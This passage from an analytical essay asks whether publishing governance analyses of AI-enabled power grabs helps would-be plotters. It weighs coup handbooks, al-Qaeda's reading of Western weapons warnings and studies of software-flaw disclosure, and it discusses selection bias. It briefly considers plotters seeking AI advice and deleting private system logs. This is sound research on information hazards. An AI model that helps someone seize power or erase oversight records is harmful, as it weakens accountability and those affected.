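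The memo is much better evidence of how an idea spread than the story about Oufkir's book. Al-Zawahiri wrote it at the time, for a colleague, with no apparent reason to flatter his enemies. It still falls short of proof, because he was arguing for a weapons programme and the claim that the enemy feared these weapons supported his case. He also names no particular speech or article, so nobody can estimate the uplift from any one warning.

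The baseline is also uncertain, because al-Qaeda's leaders might well have turned to chemical and biological weapons a little later even if Western officials had said nothing. In 1995 the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo released nerve gas in the Tokyo underground, and the attack was reported worldwide. A former member of al-Qaeda testified in 2001 that the group had tried to buy uranium in the early 1990s, so its interest in weapons of mass destruction did not begin with the officials' warnings.

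Al-Qaeda started a small programme, which al-Zawahiri oversaw, but it never carried out a mass-casualty attack with either kind of weapon. The warnings may have made an attempt more likely while leading al-Qaeda to overestimate its chance of success. In the earlier invented example, a publication likewise made attempts more common and each one less likely to succeed. An adversary who wastes effort on too difficult a project may do less harm, but the outcome could have been different if al-Qaeda had recruited better scientists.

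The same computer shows that authors cannot choose their readers. *Tips for the Traveling Terrorist* (Cullison, 2004) describes al-Qaeda manuals that quote at great length from *The Revolt*, a memoir by the Israeli leader Menachem Begin about fighting British rule in Palestine. The long quotations are strong evidence that the manuals' writers had read Begin. They do not show that he changed what al-Qaeda did, because writers often quote an authority to support something they already believe.

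### Which cases leave evidence

All these cases come from a record that is incomplete because people assembled it for other reasons. Police search the homes of plotters who fail but not of those who succeed, because successful plotters take control of the police. Journalists report that a general owned a coup manual, but they don't report when a general didn't own one.

An invented example shows how large this distortion can be. Suppose plotters use a handbook in 40 of 100 plots, and it raises their chance of success from 40% to 60%.

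| | Plots | Succeed | Fail and are searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plotters used the handbook | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| Plotters did not use it | 60 | 24 | 36 |

Investigators find 16 handbooks, all belonging to people who failed. They might conclude that the handbook is useless or even harmful, although it raised the chance of success by half. Handbooks turn up in 31% of the searches. If the handbook had made no difference, and every plot had a 50% chance of success, they would turn up in 40%. To tell these two cases apart, investigators would need to know how many plotters used the handbook, including those who succeeded.

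Selection can also exaggerate influence. People remember publications that they can connect to a dramatic event and forget the others. Many books, articles and lectures have described how governments fall, and most are not linked to a famous plot. A list of historical analogues is therefore mostly a list of publications that somebody suspected. Dividing the number of harmful cases by the length of that list would greatly overstate the risk from a typical publication. The list can also lead to underestimates, because it misses cases in which readers learned something and kept quiet.

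A fair sample would begin with publications instead of plots. Researchers could list every book on coups published in a given decade, then look for traces of each one in the same archives. Nobody seems to have done this. Even if someone did, most archives would contain no traces, and researchers could not tell whether nobody had used a book or its users had left no papers.

### Counting attacks on software flaws

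Computer security researchers can come much closer to a fair sample, because they can list flaws first and then look for attacks. In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) chose 328 software flaws at random from a public database. They used traffic that 14 honeypots (decoy computers set up to attract attackers) recorded over nine periods of about a week between November 2002 and December 2003. Because they had stored all the traffic, they could later identify attacks on flaws that were still secret at the time, and they used those flaws as a control group.

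On average, they estimated, disclosing a flaw without a fix added 0.74 attacks a day. The method compares how attacks on published flaws changed from one period to the next with how attacks on secret flaws changed. But one entry in their results seems to have lost a minus sign: average daily attacks on published flaws fell from 2.24 to 0.28 between two periods, and the table records a rise of 1.96. Successive changes add up to the change from the first period to the last, so the average can be recalculated from those two periods alone:

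[(0.01 − 0.22) − (0.006 − 2.38)] / 8 ≈ 0.27

The first bracket is the change for published flaws and the second is for secret ones. Attacks on both kinds fell, and the result is positive only because attacks on secret flaws fell further, from a first reading of 2.38 that was very uncertain (standard error 2.22). A separate regression, which adjusts for differences between flaws, periods and locations, estimates the effect of disclosure at 0.11 attacks per computer per day. Arora and colleagues prefer the regression, but they do not report whether that difference is statistically significant. Only 44 of the 328 flaws attracted any attacks, so a few popular ones could easily dominate the averages.

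Their data also suggest that attackers can learn from a published fix. When a flaw and its fix were published together, the first attack came an average of 16 days later, compared with 40 days when the flaw was published alone. Attackers can study a fix to see what it repairs. Similarly, they could use a safeguard recommended in a governance analysis to find the weakness it is meant to address.

Attacks on software flaws can multiply after the flaws are disclosed. Bilge and Dumitras (2012), in *Before We Knew It*, searched data from 11 million computers running Symantec's security software. They found 18 zero-day flaws, which are flaws that attackers exploit before anyone discloses them. Attacks before disclosure lasted 312 days on average, and for 15 of the flaws they reached fewer than 1,000 of the computers. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of 2 to 100,000.

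The comparison is indirect because Bilge and Dumitras counted downloads of malicious files before disclosure and detections by antivirus software afterwards. Antivirus software generally cannot detect a threat until someone has described it. They also had no control group of flaws that stayed secret. A flaw may come to light because attacks on it are already spreading, in which case some of the increase in attacks would have happened anyway. Still, an increase of several orders of magnitude is hard to attribute entirely to measurement. The first attackers did not need the disclosure, so most of its uplift probably went to people who could use a flaw but had not found it.

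Studies of famous software flaws find the same pattern. *Internet-Scale Measurement of React2Shell Exploitation Using an Active Network Telescope* (2026) reports that attackers began probing for one flaw soon after its disclosure. *A Longitudinal Measurement Study of Log4Shell Exploitation from a Reactive Network Telescope* (2026) reports that attackers were still targeting another in October 2025, almost four years after it became public. Researchers chose these flaws because they were so serious, so the same selection problem arises in this field too.

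### When disclosures doubled

A better test of whether more publication leads to more attacks became possible in 2026. In April, Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave a group of large American firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding software flaws. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared 13 of these firms with 267 Chinese firms that could not use the model. The firms with access more than doubled their disclosures, publishing about 36 extra flaws per firm each month.

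Attackers do not seem to have taken advantage. The share of these firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of publication fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4% before the launch. However, the share can fall without a drop in attacks. Mosk also compared the firms with 26 large non-Chinese companies and found no significant change in the number of exploited flaws, which stayed at about 6.5 a month. If disclosures rise by two thirds and that number stays the same, the share falls by 40%.

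This second comparison covers only flaws published in the first two months after the launch, or about 13 exploited flaws at 6.5 a month. Mosk can rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate change in either direction. The exploited share is also a poor measure of attackers' interest in the new material. People who publish demonstration code kept pace with the extra disclosures, so the supply of instructions for using the flaws increased even though attacks did not. Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and pick the most profitable flaws.

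Figures for the whole software industry fit that explanation. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, a report for the security company VulnCheck, Garrity (2026) found that disclosures of software flaws were 45% higher in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, while newly exploited flaws rose by only 10%, to 495. Attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI's help. That is 1.3%, close to the rate for flaws in general. But attacks can begin months or years after disclosure, so the counts of exploited flaws will grow.

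If capacity is also the limit for power grabs, a tenth report might add very little risk, because the few people able to act on it already have more ideas than they can use. The first report could still add a lot of risk. Mosk's data cannot show whether it would, because attackers had thousands of flaws to choose from before the programme began.

### Why software gives numbers and politics does not

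Researchers can count software attacks because each disclosed flaw has its own identifier and publication date. Attacks are frequent and automated, and computers log them. Fixes often have dates too. A researcher can therefore compare flaws that became public in March with similar ones that stayed secret until June, and observe thousands of flaws that nobody attacked.

A weakness in a political institution has no such boundaries. It may consist of a vague law, a timid auditor and a habit of deference, and analysts would describe it in different ways. A legislature may fix only part of it, or pass a rule that officials ignore. Would-be power-grabbers do not test it thousands of times a day. If they ever exploit it, they will probably exploit several others at the same time, and there will be no log of which weaknesses they had read about.

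Even for software, the measured time to exploit a flaw depends on definitions. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives an average that fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus one day in 2024, and Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) puts the latest estimate at minus seven days. Garrity reports a median of 80 days for the first half of 2026. These figures are compatible because they measure different things. The first series is the mean time from the release of a fix, in cases that Google's investigators tracked. Garrity's figure is the median time from publication to the first public evidence of an attack, across a much larger collection. A negative figure is also weak evidence about uplift from publication, because it often means that attackers started before there was anything to read.

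The dates themselves can be wrong. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, examined 3,758 flaws with evidence of attacks. For 2,401 of them, the earliest date was only the day a catalogue listed the flaw, and 875 had a date from first-hand observation. In an earlier version of the data, one program had recorded the publication of attack code as an attack. After they corrected this, the number of flaws that attackers appeared to have exploited before disclosure fell from 458 to 86.

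Bonhomme and Dulaunoy could find the error because every date in their data can be traced to the record it came from. The story about Oufkir's copy of Luttwak can't be traced this way, so if someone invented or misremembered it decades ago, there may be no way to find out.

### How closely a governance analysis resembles these cases

Each analogue shares something with a study of AI-enabled power grabs, but none shares everything that matters.

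| Analogue | Similarities | Differences |
|---|---|---|
| Coup handbooks | They describe how a small group could take power, and defenders can use them too | Officers already understood conventional force, while AI is new to most of them |
| Sharp's manual | It is free to read, and using it takes organisation | Sharp wrote for people without power and wanted them to act |
| Warnings about weapons | They tell an adversary what defenders fear, and may make it sound easy | Al-Qaeda was a distant enemy, while a power-grabber may be an official whom the warning is meant to inform |
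| Reports of software flaws | They identify a weakness so that someone can repair it | Software makers can often repair a flaw quickly, and they are seldom the attackers |

Different parts of one governance analysis resemble different analogues. Its general message, that AI could let a few people seize power, is closest to the warnings that al-Zawahiri noticed. Its account of how coups succeed is closer to Luttwak's. A passage about a specific gap in the oversight of one agency is most like a report of a software flaw. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that sounding the alarm is redundant when a technology has only one obvious misuse, but that knowledge of a particular weakness is valuable when many are hidden. Both sides are therefore likely to learn something new from the passage about a specific gap, but may learn nothing from the general message.

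The software studies should not get the most weight just because they are the only ones with numbers. They measure attempts by many strangers who risk little and can try again the next day, whereas a head of state who tries to seize power may get one chance and could lose everything. A head of state would therefore probably respond far less to a new publication than a criminal with an automated tool does. But one successful power grab could do more harm than thousands of successful attacks on software, so even a much smaller response could outweigh the benefits of publishing.

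The handbooks may instead lead us to underestimate the uplift. Officers seem to have learned little from books about coups, or from coups abroad, probably because they already knew most of what there was to learn. But a general with 30 years' experience with soldiers may have no experience with AI systems that replace them, so he may have more to learn from a report on AI-enabled power grabs than Oufkir had from Luttwak's handbook. That difference will shrink as armies and ministries become familiar with AI.

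AI use could also leave better evidence than reading a book does. If a plotter asks an AI model for advice, the provider's logs may record the date, the question, any publication the model found and how the plan changed afterwards. Such logs could supply nearly all the evidence that investigators lack for Oufkir. But they would be least likely to survive in the cases that matter most, since a head of state or the leader of an AI company could use a private system and delete its records.
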